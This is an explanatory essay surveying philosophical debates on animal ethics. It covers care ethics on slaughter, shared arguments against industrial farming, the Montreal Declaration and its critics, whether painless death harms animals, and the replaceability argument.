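Engster finds slaughter more difficult. It ends a healthy animal's life, and people may struggle to care properly for an animal they intend to kill. He cites the philosopher Rita Manning, whose sister and brother-in-law named a pig, treated him like a pet, ate him, and never raised another. But he also describes Polyface Farm in Virginia, where chickens hunt for insects on pasture and pigs root through compost. Few of these animals would have lived if nobody had wanted to eat them. Engster concludes that care ethicists can reasonably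 disagree about whether it is more caring to breed and kill such animals or not to breed them.

However, he sets conditions even for humane farmers. For example, he thinks chickens should live for at least a couple of years, but commercial farmers usually slaughter meat chickens within three months, even on free-range farms. Until the law guarantees good treatment, he wants people to give up animal products or buy them only from farmers who meet his standards.

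### What divides them about killing

All these writers think it is wrong to cause an animal pain for a trivial reason. Those who oppose killing animals for food need the further premise that caring for an animal includes protecting its life, so treating it well does not justify killing it when we could eat something else. Donovan accepts this premise for animals generally. Marie Gaille, another French philosopher, argues that humane farmers make a deceptive contract with their animals, because they offer care while planning slaughter. Curtin reaches the same conclusion for people who can choose what they eat, though he relies more on the pain and violence that killing involves.

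Noddings rejects the premise for animals we have not bonded with. Engster accepts that killing is itself uncaring, but thinks a reasonable person could decide that a happy life outweighs a quick death.

Engster's own theory gives him more reason to oppose slaughter than he acknowledges. He says that we take on a duty of care when we make an animal dependent on us for its survival, as a farmer does by breeding a pig. It would be strange if this duty covered the pig's food, bedding and company but not its life. Once the pig exists, the farmer has to choose between killing it and keeping it, even if it would never have existed without the prospect of selling its meat. If the farmer cannot afford to keep pigs he does not kill, Engster's principle that we should not create dependence unless we are prepared to provide care seems to be a reason not to breed them.

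### Pets, pigs and strangers

Regan asked what in care ethics could lead people to consider individuals they have no relationship with. Many people love a dog or a cat but have never met any of the pigs they eat. If duties come only from relationships, these people seem to owe those pigs very little.

Le Goff comes close to accepting this. She returns to Singer's tea party and argues that a woman has obligations to her own dog that she does not have to an unfamiliar pig. Donovan grants that the woman may owe more to her dog, but denies that this entitles her to eat the pig. Parents have special duties to their own children, but nobody thinks this allows them to harm other people's children. The woman does not have to choose between the animals, because both can live.

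Donovan's answer addresses harming animals but doesn't settle whom to help. Someone might spend thousands on an operation for an elderly dog while hens suffer in a shed down the road. Animal Ethics replies that people are not really caring if they ignore suffering they know about, and that the hens may be so badly off that their need outweighs the person's closeness to the dog. Curtin distinguishes caring *for* particular individuals from a more general caring *about* those we have never met. Reading about an injustice can make us care about its victims, which may lead us to get to know some of them and care for them too.

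Sztybel, reviewing Donovan and Adams's anthology, objects that care ethicists cannot widen the circle in this way because they do not act on abstract principles. But people do not always need a principle to start caring about a stranger. The philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that poetry and imagination can help us see a cow as a fellow creature. Imagination favours some animals over others, though. Noddings admits that the slaughter of baby seals revolts her, whereas the slaughter of moray eels might come as a relief. To say that she *ought* to care about the eels, we need a reason that applies whether or not anyone finds them appealing.

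In *Caring for Animals* (2017), Donovan also asks care ethicists to pay attention to both the individual animal and the political and economic systems that cause its suffering. Anyone who cares about a sow in a crate should ask why she is there, and the answer will include prices, subsidies and laws as well as the farmer's attitude. For similar reasons, Slicer (1991) rejects researchers' claim that we must choose between "us" and "them".

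The number of animals makes a political approach hard to avoid. Emmerman-Mazner (2012), in *Beyond the Basic/Nonbasic Interests Distinction*, estimates that Americans slaughtered 27.4 billion animals for food in the nearly three years she took to write her dissertation. Nobody could know more than a tiny fraction of them, but a ban on crates would protect sows that no legislator has met. To write such a law, though, legislators have to generalise about what sows need without first forming a relationship with each one.

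Care for other people can also conflict with care for animals. Emmerman-Mazner imagines that her grandmother's chicken soup is part of her Jewish culture and of their relationship. She does not think a delicious soup justifies a life of misery on a factory farm, but she recognises that refusing it would be a real loss. She proposes considering each relationship in detail and, where some harm is unavoidable, repairing the damage afterwards. A granddaughter who gives up the soup might ask her grandmother to help her create a version without chicken. Utilitarians would count the grandmother's disappointment too, but they might overlook the need to make it up to her.

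### Combining care with rights

Rights are an obvious way to protect animals that nobody knows personally. Curtin distinguishes two ways of combining rights with care. In a practical alliance, care ethicists campaign alongside rights advocates and use the language of rights when it helps. In a conceptual alliance, they also accept that rights explain why it is wrong to mistreat animals. Curtin supports only the practical alliance. Engster says utilitarian and rights arguments are still useful because care ethics does not tell us how much an animal's life is worth.

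The political theorist Susan Moller Okin proposed uniting justice and care more closely. She argued that thinking about justice from the point of view of every particular person we might turn out to be requires empathy as well as universal principles. Curtin replies that this still requires equal concern for everyone, whereas care ethicists allow us to be more concerned about some individuals than others. He is right about this difference, but unequal concern is hardly a strength when the question is whether we may kill an unfamiliar pig.

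Donovan says that care ethicists do not have to give up principles, and one of hers is opposition to killing animals. In practice this is very close to a right to life, because it protects a pig whether or not anybody has met it and however much people would enjoy eating it.

Whether Donovan's view is still care ethics depends on what gives the pig this protection. A campaigner might want legal rights for pigs because she cares about them and cannot look after them all herself. Her reasons would come from care, and the law would be a means of acting on them. But Donovan seems to think that people ought to listen to the pig because it already has a claim on them. If so, we discover the claim through careful attention rather than create it, and her theory is fundamentally a theory of rights.

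Another possibility is to give every sentient animal a right not to be killed or tortured, and to let relationships create further duties, such as paying for one's own dog's operation. This avoids the most serious part of the partiality objection, but only the further duties come from care. The theory of rights, rather than care ethics, would explain why the woman at the tea party should not eat the ham.

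## Agreement against industrial farming, and its limits

Singer, Regan, Hursthouse and Engster all condemn factory farming, and so did Scruton, who thought decent people should eat meat. They give different reasons, but each could accept this argument:

1. It is wrong to cause animals severe harm without a serious justification.
2. Industrial farming causes animals severe harm.
3. For people who have other adequate food, taste, custom and low prices are not a serious justification.
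4. So it is wrong to farm animals industrially to feed such people.

The qualification about other food matters because some people would go hungry or fall ill without animal products. The argument has no premise about rights, total welfare, virtues or relationships, so people with different moral theories, or none, can accept it.

### Premises that almost everyone accepts

In *Regarding The Last Frontier Of Bigotry*, the American philosopher David DeGrazia starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause others extensive unnecessary harm without their consent. He worded it so that few people would dispute it. "Extensive" excludes trivial harms, and "without their consent" excludes harms that people willingly accept, such as a boxer's bruises.

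A critic may say that "others" means only other people. DeGrazia replies that everyone in the debate thinks it is wrong to smash an animal to death for fun. This would be wrong even if it affected no human, so the obvious explanation is that it harms the animal.

Mylan Engel, another American philosopher, argues that beliefs his readers probably already hold commit them to giving up meat. These beliefs are that a world with less unnecessary suffering is better than one with more, and that a good person tries not to make the world worse. A reader could avoid the conclusion by dropping one of them, but it is hard to stop believing that pointless suffering is bad.

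DeGrazia thinks that to condemn factory farming we need only agree that animals' interests count for something, and that talk of "animal rights" has hidden this. Some people who say that animals have rights mean only that their interests count for something. Others mean that an animal's interest counts as much as a human's comparable interest. Regan means that we may not sacrifice an animal's most important interests even to produce more good overall. DeGrazia criticises a book in which Regan and Carl Cohen debate rights of this last kind as if the only choices were to end all harmful use of animals or to leave things much as they are.

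This makes the argument suitable for most people, who, according to *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, think that animals matter morally but far less than humans. Nozick suggested, without endorsing, a version of this view in which people have rights but animals have only interests, which we may sacrifice for the greater good. Someone who held it could defend an experiment on mice that saved many lives. To defend factory farming, they would have to show that cheap meat benefits people more than the farming harms animals, even after giving less weight to the animals' harm.

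### From the premises to the farms

The harm is easy to document. DeGrazia describes the life of an American laying hen. The hatchery gasses, suffocates or grinds up her brothers because they will never lay eggs. She lives in crowded, unnatural conditions. When she is worn out, workers pack her into a crate for a journey that may last days, without food or water. At the slaughterhouse they hang her upside down on a moving line, and federal humane slaughter law does not protect her. DeGrazia concludes that such hens would be better off never having existed, and says the same of chickens raised for meat, pigs and veal calves. Premise 2 does not require this conclusion, since a life can include severe harm and still be worth living.

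Francione estimates that people kill about 80 billion land animals for food each year. According to Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020*, about 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. The global share is harder to establish because many people in poorer countries keep a few animals outdoors.

An economic objection to Premise 3 is that we need factory farms to protect people's livelihoods. Like Singer, DeGrazia replies that the losses from closing them would occur only once. He adds that companies selling plant-based foods would gain roughly what meat companies lost, and that pollution and grain waste would fall. This may be too optimistic, since a slaughterhouse worker who loses her job may not find one at a plant-based food company. But that is a reason to compensate her rather than keep the farms open.

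The four frameworks support the premises in different ways:

| Framework | Why severe harm needs a serious justification | What is harmful about industrial farming | Why taste, custom and price are not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Suffering counts whoever feels it | The animals suffer far more than they enjoy | Diners lose little by eating something else |
| Rights | Animals have claims that other people's gains do not cancel | Farmers confine, injure and kill animals as resources | Benefits of this kind cannot override a right |
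| Virtue ethics | Hurting animals for a trivial purpose is cruel | The animals suffer, and it would be dishonest to deny it | Temperate people do not put the pleasures of food before compassion |
| Care ethics | Caring people respond to pain, especially in animals that depend on them | Farmers make animals dependent and then neglect their needs | Wanting a cheap meal does not cancel a responsibility |

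The table shows more agreement about a practice than about morality. Regan would say that premise 1 is true but too weak, because it is wrong for farmers to treat animals as resources even when they have a serious reason. *How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?* explains that rights theorists and utilitarians often reach the same conclusion in practice, but rights theorists may reject in principle some acts, such as taking away an animal's freedom, that utilitarians would allow if they led to a better outcome.

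DeGrazia admits that the argument does not settle what we should do about seafood or meat from family farms. He points out that family farmers also brand, dehorn and castrate animals without anaesthetic and separate mothers from their young. If a farmer stopped doing these things and killed the animals painlessly, we would have to decide whether a painless death is a severe harm before we could condemn the farm.

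### The Montreal Declaration

Three philosophers, Martin Gibert, Valéry Giroux and François Jaquet, tried to get their colleagues to agree publicly on something stronger. They belong to GRÉEA, a Canadian animal ethics research group, and released the Montreal Declaration on 4 October 2022. Animal Ethics' *The Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* (2022), which reproduces the text, reports more than 500 signatories from over 40 countries. GRÉEA's *Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation* (2022) reports almost 550. All the signatories specialise in moral or political philosophy.

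The signatories say they come from different philosophical traditions and rarely agree with one another. They argue first that mammals, birds, fish and many invertebrates are sentient and so have interests. We seriously harm those interests when we injure a pig, keep a salmon in captivity or kill a calf for meat, and most of us could avoid causing these harms and still be healthy. Species is no more relevant than skin colour or sex, and greater intelligence does not make a person's interest in avoiding pain count for more. The signatories conclude that animal exploitation is unjust and that we should work to end it, especially by closing slaughterhouses, banning fishing and developing plant-based food systems.

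Anyone who signs this goes well beyond DeGrazia's argument. They reject speciesism, whereas his argument does not assume that animals deserve equal consideration. They also call for an end to all slaughterhouses, including those that serve humane farms. Scruton would find it hard to sign, as would a utilitarian who defends humane meat.

Even so, the words "exploitation" and "unnecessary" leave a good deal open. At the start, the signatories condemn exploitation "insofar as it involves unnecessary violence and harm", which leaves open whether harmless uses or necessary harms are wrong. By the end, they call exploitation fundamentally unjust because it harms animals unnecessarily, which assumes that all exploitation does so. If "exploitation" means harmful and unnecessary use, the conclusion follows, but people can still disagree about whether keeping hens for their eggs is exploitation. If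 it means any use of animals for human benefit, the signatories need a further argument about harmless uses. They do not mention medical experiments, which many people think are necessary.

The declaration shows that philosophers who disagree about theory can agree on a demanding political programme. It is weaker evidence that their theories lead to that programme, because a signature does not show which theory someone holds or whether they used it to reach their conclusion. People also chose whether to sign, and the organisers did not publish how many declined.

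### Two philosophers who would not sign

Francione refused to sign because he thought the declaration did not ask for enough. In The Abolitionist Approach's *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, he gives five reasons, including that the signatories do not reject all use of animals. He observes that nearly every animal charity opposes "exploitation", yet many give awards to companies that sell supposedly humane products.

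He also complains that the declaration mentions no individual obligations, such as a moral duty to be vegan. He thinks closing slaughterhouses would achieve nothing while people still wanted meat, because companies would replace any that closed. This is a good objection to closing a few slaughterhouses one at a time, but a weaker one to a legal ban. However, a democratic government would struggle to pass a ban while most voters ate meat.

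His third reason concerns the word "unnecessary". Francione thinks that eating animals is necessary only under real compulsion, as when someone is starving on a desert island. A looser standard would let people call inconvenience a necessity. He gives the example of a traveller at an airport where the only food without animal ingredients is fruit and potato chips. The traveller may be annoyed, but does not need to eat a ham sandwich. Francione reports that some of the declaration's supporters make exceptions for travelling and eating out.

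Francione's fourth reason is that even a strict test of necessity could still allow animal experiments, so the signatories should have called for an end to animals' status as property. His last reason is that they do not recognise that sentience alone gives an animal an interest in continuing to live. They come close when they say that killing a calf for meat harms its most fundamental interests, but they do not say whether this is because the calf is sentient or because it has some further capacity. Francione suspects that some of them think a painless death does not harm the simplest sentient animals.

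Francione offered to sign if the organisers added a paragraph saying that all sentient animals are persons, that we must end all animal use and abolish animals' status as property, and that veganism is obligatory now. This would have removed the ambiguity, but many people would probably not have signed. Francione exaggerates when he says that the declaration means whatever anyone wants it to mean, since it calls for a ban on fishing, which few people who eat fish want. But he is right that its supporters agree less about the uses of animals than the word "exploitation" suggests.

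The philosopher Julian Friedland, in *Avoiding Anthropomoralism*, refused for the opposite reason. He thinks becoming vegan may be admirable but is not a duty, and that the signatories confuse the two. He distinguishes persons, who can think about their distant future and choose how to live, from beings that are merely sentient. He argues that a fish has no interest equivalent to a person's interest in self-determination, so the principle that equivalent interests count equally cannot justify a ban on fishing. He compares such a ban to equating a mousetrap with the hanging of a human being. He also accepts that some animals are replaceable, meaning that we may kill them painlessly if others with equally pleasant lives take their place.

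Friedland is right that a person usually has more to lose by dying than a fish does. But the signatories acknowledge that complex mental abilities can create additional interests, so they can agree that hanging a man is much worse than killing a mouse. They deny only that such abilities make someone's pain matter more. To defend fishing, Friedland needs to show that people's interest in eating fish outweighs what the fish lose, and pointing out that fish lack self-determination does not show this.

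He also warns that people who oppose all unnecessary suffering may have to oppose later abortions, if a fetus can feel pain. But a signatory can deny that this harm is unnecessary, because a pregnant woman has a very strong interest in deciding whether to carry a pregnancy, much stronger than anyone's interest in eating tuna.

Even so, Friedland allows that we might reasonably ban cruel methods of fishing, hunting birds and factory-farming chickens. He and Francione therefore both object to the way chickens are factory-farmed, though they disagree about nearly everything else in the declaration.

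### Can the same theories defend killing?

*Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* (2025) challenges this apparent agreement. Its forty authors, most of them in wildlife science, conservation and related fields, present an argument for killing animals from each of eight ethical frameworks. They say they do not commit themselves to any of these arguments, but they want to show that calling intentional killing "categorically unethical" is a mistake. They believe the frameworks converge on allowing it in some circumstances.

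The consequentialist defence of killing some animals is that it can reduce suffering or increase well-being overall. Nearly all consequentialists would accept this and disagree only about when it is true. Proposed examples include culling invasive species and medical research. But the same reasoning counts against industrial chicken farming, where killing is part of a system that causes enormous suffering for a modest gain.

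For the rights view, they use Regan's "miniride" principle, which says that when we cannot avoid harming someone and every individual would suffer equal harm, we should override the rights of the few rather than the many. They apply it to killing rats on an island where the rats kill large numbers of seabirds, and suggest that it could also support some recreational hunting. That would be a surprising use of the principle, since Regan called for an end to sport hunting. The principle does not justify killing pigs for bacon, because this does not save a larger number of pigs.

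Some writers argue that compassion sometimes requires killing, for instance when an animal is mortally wounded. Hursthouse agrees that a compassionate person would kill a bird that her cat has mauled. But these writers also argue that virtue is socially constructed, so killing for food may be virtuous if society agrees that it serves the common good. Hursthouse would not accept this, because a slave-owner is not made just by his neighbours' approval of slavery.

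Their argument from care ethics is the weakest of the eight. They reason that we have strong obligations only to animals we have a caring relationship with, and that since nobody has such a relationship with all animals, it is permissible to kill some or even most of them. By the same reasoning, we could kill most people, since nobody has a caring relationship with everyone. As Donovan replied to Le Goff, owing more to our own pets does not entitle us to kill other animals.

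The four remaining frameworks are religious ethics, contractarianism, particularism and environmental ethics. The religious argument is that if religion determines what is right, and a religion permits killing animals, then killing them is right. It will convince only people who accept that religion's authority. The contractarian argument is that self-interested people choosing rules would protect only rational beings. Regan objects that this leaves out young children too. The environmental argument puts the health of an ecosystem above the individual, so killing is acceptable if it helps the ecosystem or makes no difference to it. A sentiocentrist would reject the starting points of the contractarian and environmental arguments, and would accept that of the religious argument only if the religion taught that all sentient beings count.

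Particularists judge each case on its details instead of applying general principles. On the authors' account, we need a good reason to kill an animal, and local customs and laws determine which reasons are good enough. Particularists need not accept that standard, because they can judge case by case and still think a local custom is cruel. Citing DeGrazia, the authors concede that factory farming may be unethical on this approach, but they also quote other researchers who say that we should not put animal rights before people's right to food. That is a reason to make exceptions for people who lack other food, and premise 3 already allows those exceptions.

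The main text assumes that animals have moral standing. A supplement, *An additional deontological argument that supports intentional animal killing by humans*, sets this assumption aside and presents the argument that only beings with a rational nature have moral standing, so we may kill any animal. Like Cohen, the argument's defenders say that babies have such a nature even though they cannot yet reason. The argument would justify industrial slaughter, but only because it denies that animals have moral standing.

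*Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* shows that the best versions of several frameworks allow some killing, such as ending the life of an animal in hopeless agony. In other cases, it shows only that some version of a framework allows killing. The paper refutes the view that killing animals is always wrong, but few of the philosophers it criticises hold that view. Regan allowed killing in self-defence, and Hursthouse and Curtin would let hungry people eat animals when they have no other food.

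The frameworks also converge less closely than the authors suggest. One theory may allow a vet to put down a dog, while another allows a hunter to shoot a deer, but theories that allow different acts do not agree about either act. Zhang's principles about killing on Mondays and Tuesdays fail to agree in the same way. The authors end by suggesting that humans have a responsibility to kill animals in the ways these arguments support. This does not follow, because an act can be permissible without being a duty.

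### What philosophers say about eating animals

In 2020, PhilPapers, an online research service for philosophers, asked members of the profession whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* has answers to this question from 1,764 people, who could choose more than one option:

| View | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Eating both meat and other animal products is permissible | 48.0% |
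| Eating other animal products is permissible, but not meat | 26.5% |
| Eating neither is permissible | 18.4% |
| Other | 12.5% |

About 45 per cent therefore thought it was wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. Among specialists in normative ethics, who study theories of right and wrong, the figure was about 49 per cent. That is a large share to object to a practice most people consider normal, but well short of a consensus.

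When the survey asked about moral theories, 37 per cent of respondents favoured virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology (the family of duty-based theories that includes most rights theories) and 31 per cent consequentialism, again with some choosing more than one. Care ethics was not an option. The organisers published a list of the strongest correlations between answers, which included none weaker than about 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. The list has no correlation between a moral theory and a view about eating animals, but consequentialism had a correlation of 0.42 with the view that one should push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

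Any link between philosophers' theories and their views about meat was probably not very strong. This could be because the theories lead to similar conclusions about meat, or because philosophers decide what to eat for other reasons and rarely apply their theories to the question. Younger philosophers were more likely to favour veganism, with a correlation of 0.27, which suggests that people's views partly depend on when they grew up.

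These figures do not measure agreement about industrial farming. The question was about ordinary circumstances, so one respondent may have pictured a supermarket chicken and another a neighbour's free-range flock. Scruton would have said that eating meat is permissible, but he condemned battery farms. The sample is also imperfect, because only 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed the survey.

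### Why one purchase is a separate question

Even if we agree that factory farming is wrong, a shopper still has to decide whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. The bird is already dead, so she cannot help it by leaving it on the shelf.

Utilitarians look at the likely effects on other birds. Abbate explains in *Veganism, (Almost) Harm-Free Animal Flesh, and Nonmaleficence* that utilitarians such as Singer and Alastair Norcross think it is wrong to eat factory-farmed products because it causes great suffering. Whether a single purchase does so depends on how the shop and its suppliers respond. By Singer's threshold argument, if the shop orders chickens in crates of 25, the woman has a 1 in 25 chance of sparing 25 birds by not buying one, which is one bird in expectation.

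Real markets are less responsive than this. Shops throw away some unsold meat, and when demand falls, lower prices may lead other people to buy more. So she might spare only half a bird, or a tenth of one, in expectation. In the earlier example, the chicken's life contained 100 more units of suffering than pleasure, and the four diners together lost only 8 units by eating lentils, so buying the chicken is wrong if it leads farmers to raise more than 0.08 of a bird in expectation. The utilitarian case for abstaining can therefore hold even in a fairly unresponsive market, but it fails if the expected effect is close to zero.

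DeGrazia argues that we should make every reasonable effort not to give financial support to institutions that cause extensive unnecessary harm. His argument doesn't depend on the effect of a single purchase. He imagines someone who says, "I'm not kicking cats to death", and explains that he only pays another person to do it. The comparison is not exact, because this man is paying for future kicks, while the shopper is paying for a bird that is already dead. She is more like the man in Curnutt's example who bought a lamp made from the remains of murder victims, because that harm had also already been done.

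Rights theorists need a rule of this kind too. The farmer and the slaughterhouse violate the chicken's rights, but the shopper neither raises nor kills the chicken. To show that she acts wrongly, rights theorists have to say either that people should not pay for violations of rights or that they should not benefit from them. Under the first rule, she may eat leftover chicken that a friend is about to throw away, but under the second she should refuse it.

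DeGrazia's rule allows some exceptions because it requires only reasonable effort. He objects to people who routinely buy factory-farmed food, but would not condemn someone who generally avoids it and occasionally makes an exception. Francione would condemn that person, unless they had no real choice.

Virtue ethicists ask what the purchase shows about the shopper. One woman buys the chicken because she has never cared how it lived, and another because she is exhausted, has little money and needs to feed three children. Both purchases support the same company and have the same effect on farmers, but only the first seems callous. A virtue ethicist may also criticise someone whose choice harms nobody. If a man knows how the birds live and enjoys free leftovers from a friend's meal without any discomfort, Hursthouse could reasonably say that he lacks compassion. A care ethicist might be more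 concerned about the friend, and whether refusing the food would damage their relationship or start a useful conversation.

These answers often agree. A well-off shopper who buys factory-farmed chicken every week probably increases the number of birds farmers raise, helps fund the system and shows too little concern for the animals. The answers differ in some cases, such as when a shop would otherwise throw a chicken away at closing time. If the sale won't affect the shop's next order, a utilitarian has no objection to buying the bird. DeGrazia's rule still counts against it because the money goes to a business that sells factory-farmed meat, though he might allow an exception.

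A law would spare shoppers some of these decisions. Faunalytics reports that about half of American adults support a ban on factory farming, although only about one in twenty said in 2018 that they were vegetarian. Someone who supports a ban but still buys the meat is not necessarily a hypocrite, since she may think that a ban would change what everyone buys while her own shopping makes no difference. But if she votes because of the very small chance that her vote will decide an election, she should take the same kind of chance seriously when she shops.

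## Killing animals without pain

DeGrazia's argument against industrial farming does not cover a farmer who gives pigs good lives and then kills them without pain or fear. But the pigs still die young. According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, pigs can live about fifteen years and chickens about eight, but farmers usually kill pigs at about six months and chickens before they are a year old. Feeding a full-grown animal costs money and adds no meat.

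Some defenders of humane farming think a painless death does a pig little or no harm. Others accept that it harms the pig but think the farmer makes up for this by raising another pig that would not otherwise have existed.

### Does a painless death harm an animal?

On the deprivation account, death is bad for us when it takes away a future that would have been good for us. Ben Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, applies this to cattle:

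1. A death is bad for someone exactly when it makes their life as a whole go less well than it otherwise would have.
2. Death sometimes makes a cow's life as a whole go less well than it otherwise would have.
3. So death is sometimes bad for a cow.

To accept premise 2, we need only grant that pleasure is good for cows and that some cows would have had more pleasure than pain if they had lived longer. Bradley says "sometimes" because a cow with only pain ahead of her loses nothing by dying.

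Francione makes the broader claim that every sentient being has an interest in continuing to live. His best argument for this is that death deprives a being of the experiences it would have had. But that gives an animal an interest in living only if those experiences would have been worth having.

Chris Belshaw, in *Against Veganism*, argues that a painless death is not bad for the animals we usually eat, because they have no consciously formulated desire to survive. He allows that whales, elephants, chimpanzees and even dogs may be exceptions. In Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, he compares animals with trees, which send out roots for water and grow new tissue over their wounds. Something bad happens to a tree when it dies, but not in a way that gives us a reason to save it, and Belshaw thinks the same is true of a cow that dies painlessly. The comparison is poor because the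 cow, unlike the tree, would have enjoyed another summer in the field.

Belshaw has a better argument in The Philosopher. If death is bad simply because of the future it takes away, the worst death is that of a healthy fetus with decades ahead of it. Few people believe this, so he concludes that a desire for the future must matter too. But he acknowledges that young children also lack this desire, and it is much harder to deny that a painless death is bad for a healthy toddler.

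According to Bradley, Belshaw really requires a "categorical" desire, a term from Bernard Williams. A categorical desire does not depend on our being alive, so it can give us a reason to stay alive. A bedridden woman who is tired of life may want painkillers, but only if she is going to be alive to need them. By contrast, a novelist who wants to finish her book has a reason to go on living.

Bradley thinks cows can have categorical desires. He imagines a cow walking towards some grass it has seen when a cannonball kills it instantly. The cow simply wanted the grass, not the grass on condition that it stayed alive. Bradley also denies that death is bad only for those who have categorical desires. If the bedridden woman would have found new things to live for within a few days, her death is bad for her even though she does not have those desires yet.

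Ruth Cigman set a higher standard, on which death is a misfortune only for those who can understand it as closing off a possible future forever. They don't have to accept this idea, so people who believe in an afterlife can still meet the standard. Bradley replies that infants and toddlers cannot understand this either. Something can also be bad for us without our knowing why. Eating chocolate is bad for a dog even though the dog does not know that it is poisonous.

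### The time-relative interest account

McMahan accepts that death is bad because of what it takes away, but he also wants to explain why the death of a twenty-year-old seems so much worse than the death of a newly fertilised egg. The egg loses more years, but it has no thoughts, plans or memories to connect it with the person it would have become. On his time-relative interest account, our interest in a future good depends both on how good it will be and on how strongly we are psychologically connected now to ourselves at that time. One simple way to express this is:

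I = c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2 + … + c_n g_n

Here g_t is the amount of good the animal would enjoy in year t, and c_t is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the animal now is connected to itself in that year. McMahan does not say exactly how to weigh the two factors, so the formula is only an illustration.

Most animals live largely in the present, though McMahan suspects that pigs are more connected to their futures than cows are, and cows more than chickens. On his account, an animal's death is less bad than a person's because the animal usually has less good ahead of it and is less connected to that good. Pain the animal feels now is not discounted in this way, so his account gives some support to the common belief that hurting an animal is worse than killing it painlessly.

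### If pain matters, does death matter too?

Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, examines the view that we have strong reasons not to cause animals intense pain but no strong reasons not to kill them. She calls this the "Surprising Claim" and argues against it, with animals such as dogs, cats, cows and pigs in mind:

1. If it is wrong to cause animals intense pain without a justification, this is partly because animals have moral status.
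2. It is also partly because significantly harming anything with moral status is wrong without a justification.
3. Painlessly killing a healthy animal in the prime of life significantly harms it.
4. So if it is wrong to cause animals intense pain without a justification, it is also wrong to kill healthy animals in their prime without one.

Someone could reject premise 3 by saying that death merely prevents something good, and that we do not usually harm people by withholding benefits. If I write an acquaintance a cheque for $200 on a whim and then tear it up, I do not have to justify myself. Harman replies that deafening someone also merely takes away something good, but clearly harms them. Physically interfering with people in a way that deprives them of a benefit usually harms them, and killing an animal interferes with it in this way.

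A more elaborate reply is that a cat has no moral status, but each brief stage of its life does. A stage can be in pain, but it loses nothing when the cat dies, because it would not have lasted anyway. Harman imagines a young cat that needs a painful operation and will then have a long, happy life. We think it is permissible to operate. But if only stages mattered, the vet would be hurting one being to benefit others, which Harman thinks is normally wrong. Harman's objection will not persuade utilitarians, who allow harming one being when it benefits others enough.

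Harman also argues against McMahan with the example of a horse called Tommy. If nobody treats Tommy's illness, he will have five ordinary years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. If a vet operates now, he will have two weeks of milder pain and fifteen healthy years. Operating is clearly permissible. But if a horse has almost no psychological connection to itself five years later, Tommy now has no interest in avoiding the agony, so McMahan seems unable to justify the operation.

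McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years whether or not the vet operates. Tommy will then have a strong interest in avoiding agony, and we should count that future interest as well as his present ones. McMahan thinks a different case poses a bigger problem. Suppose an animal will die painlessly unless we save it. If we save it, it will have a few happy days, then five years that are neither good nor bad, and finally a few weeks of terrible suffering. Its present interests seem to favour saving it, since the happy days are near and the suffering is far off, but it would plainly be better to let it die.

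To avoid this result, McMahan draws on the common belief that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life will be miserable, but little or no reason to create someone just because they will be happy. He applies this to an animal's later life, so that distant suffering counts in full even when distant happiness does not. On the combined view, however, if an animal had to suffer for a few days to gain ten happy years that would begin five years from now, it might be better to let the animal die. McMahan admits that this is implausible, but not that it is highly implausible.

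He has a good answer to the case of Tommy, but his account does not show that painless killing needs no justification. A cow that dies today loses the pleasure of a month's grazing, and it is connected to itself over that month. McMahan doubts that the extra pleasure people get from eating beef instead of a vegetarian meal usually outweighs even that loss.

### Can a new life make up for a death?

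In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because there would be no pigs if nobody ate them. This is an early version of the replaceability argument, the claim that creating an animal with at least as good a life can make up for painlessly killing another. Delon reports in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that the campaigner Henry Salt mocked it as "the logic of the larder". Salt thought it was nonsense to compare existing with never existing, since in the second case nobody is there to be better or worse off.

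Suppose a smallholder has room for one sheep at a time, and each sheep enjoys 10 units of welfare a year. The smallholder could keep the same sheep for ten years. Or she could kill each sheep painlessly at the age of two and replace it, so that five sheep live on her land over the same period. The results are:

| What we count | One sheep for ten years | Five sheep for two years each |
|---|---|---|
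| Total welfare | 100 | 100 |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 5 per life | 95 | 75 |
| Welfare of the first sheep only | 100 | 20 |

On the total view, good lives added to the world count just as benefits to existing beings do. Someone who holds this view will be indifferent between the two policies if nobody else is affected. But the smallholder also gets meat from five young sheep, so on this view even a little pleasure from eating it makes killing them the better policy.

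The first sheep loses 80 units of welfare if the smallholder kills it at two. If its weak psychological connection to its future reduces the importance of this loss to a tenth, its interest in living on is worth 8. This discount weakens the complaint the sheep has now, but it does not change the total in the table, because the later years would still have contained 80 units.

A utilitarian can make replacement harder to justify by setting a critical level, an amount of welfare that a new life must exceed to improve the world. This idea is associated with the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson. If the level is 5, we subtract 5 from the welfare in each life. The single long life is then worth 100 − 5 = 95, and the five short ones are worth 5 × (20 − 5) = 75, so the smallholder should keep the first sheep.

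The sheep is still replaceable in principle. If each of the five short-lived sheep enjoyed 12 units a year, their lives would also be worth 95 in total, and at 13 units a year the smallholder should kill and replace them. A critical level also has a drawback. Creating a lamb that would have only 3 units of welfare in its whole life would count as making the world worse, even though the lamb's life would be worth living.

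Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) combined economic models of farming and research with ethical criteria that considered both the number of animals and their welfare. They found that, where using animals is morally acceptable, unregulated markets produce too many food animals. They concluded that farm animals need legal "bills of rights".

Singer points out that the replaceability argument cannot defend factory farms, because the animals there do not have good lives. Its premise that creating happy beings is good might also require us to replace most humans with a much larger number of happy mice. If meat-eaters say that creating happy people is better, they should stop eating meat, because most land can feed more people if we grow plants on it.

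Singer also imagines parents who have their child cloned in case the child needs an organ. Scientists alter the clones so that they never develop mentally beyond infancy, and carers keep them happy until doctors kill them painlessly. A modern Leslie Stephen could say that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones. Anyone who finds this horrifying but accepts the same argument about pigs needs to explain the difference without appealing to species alone.

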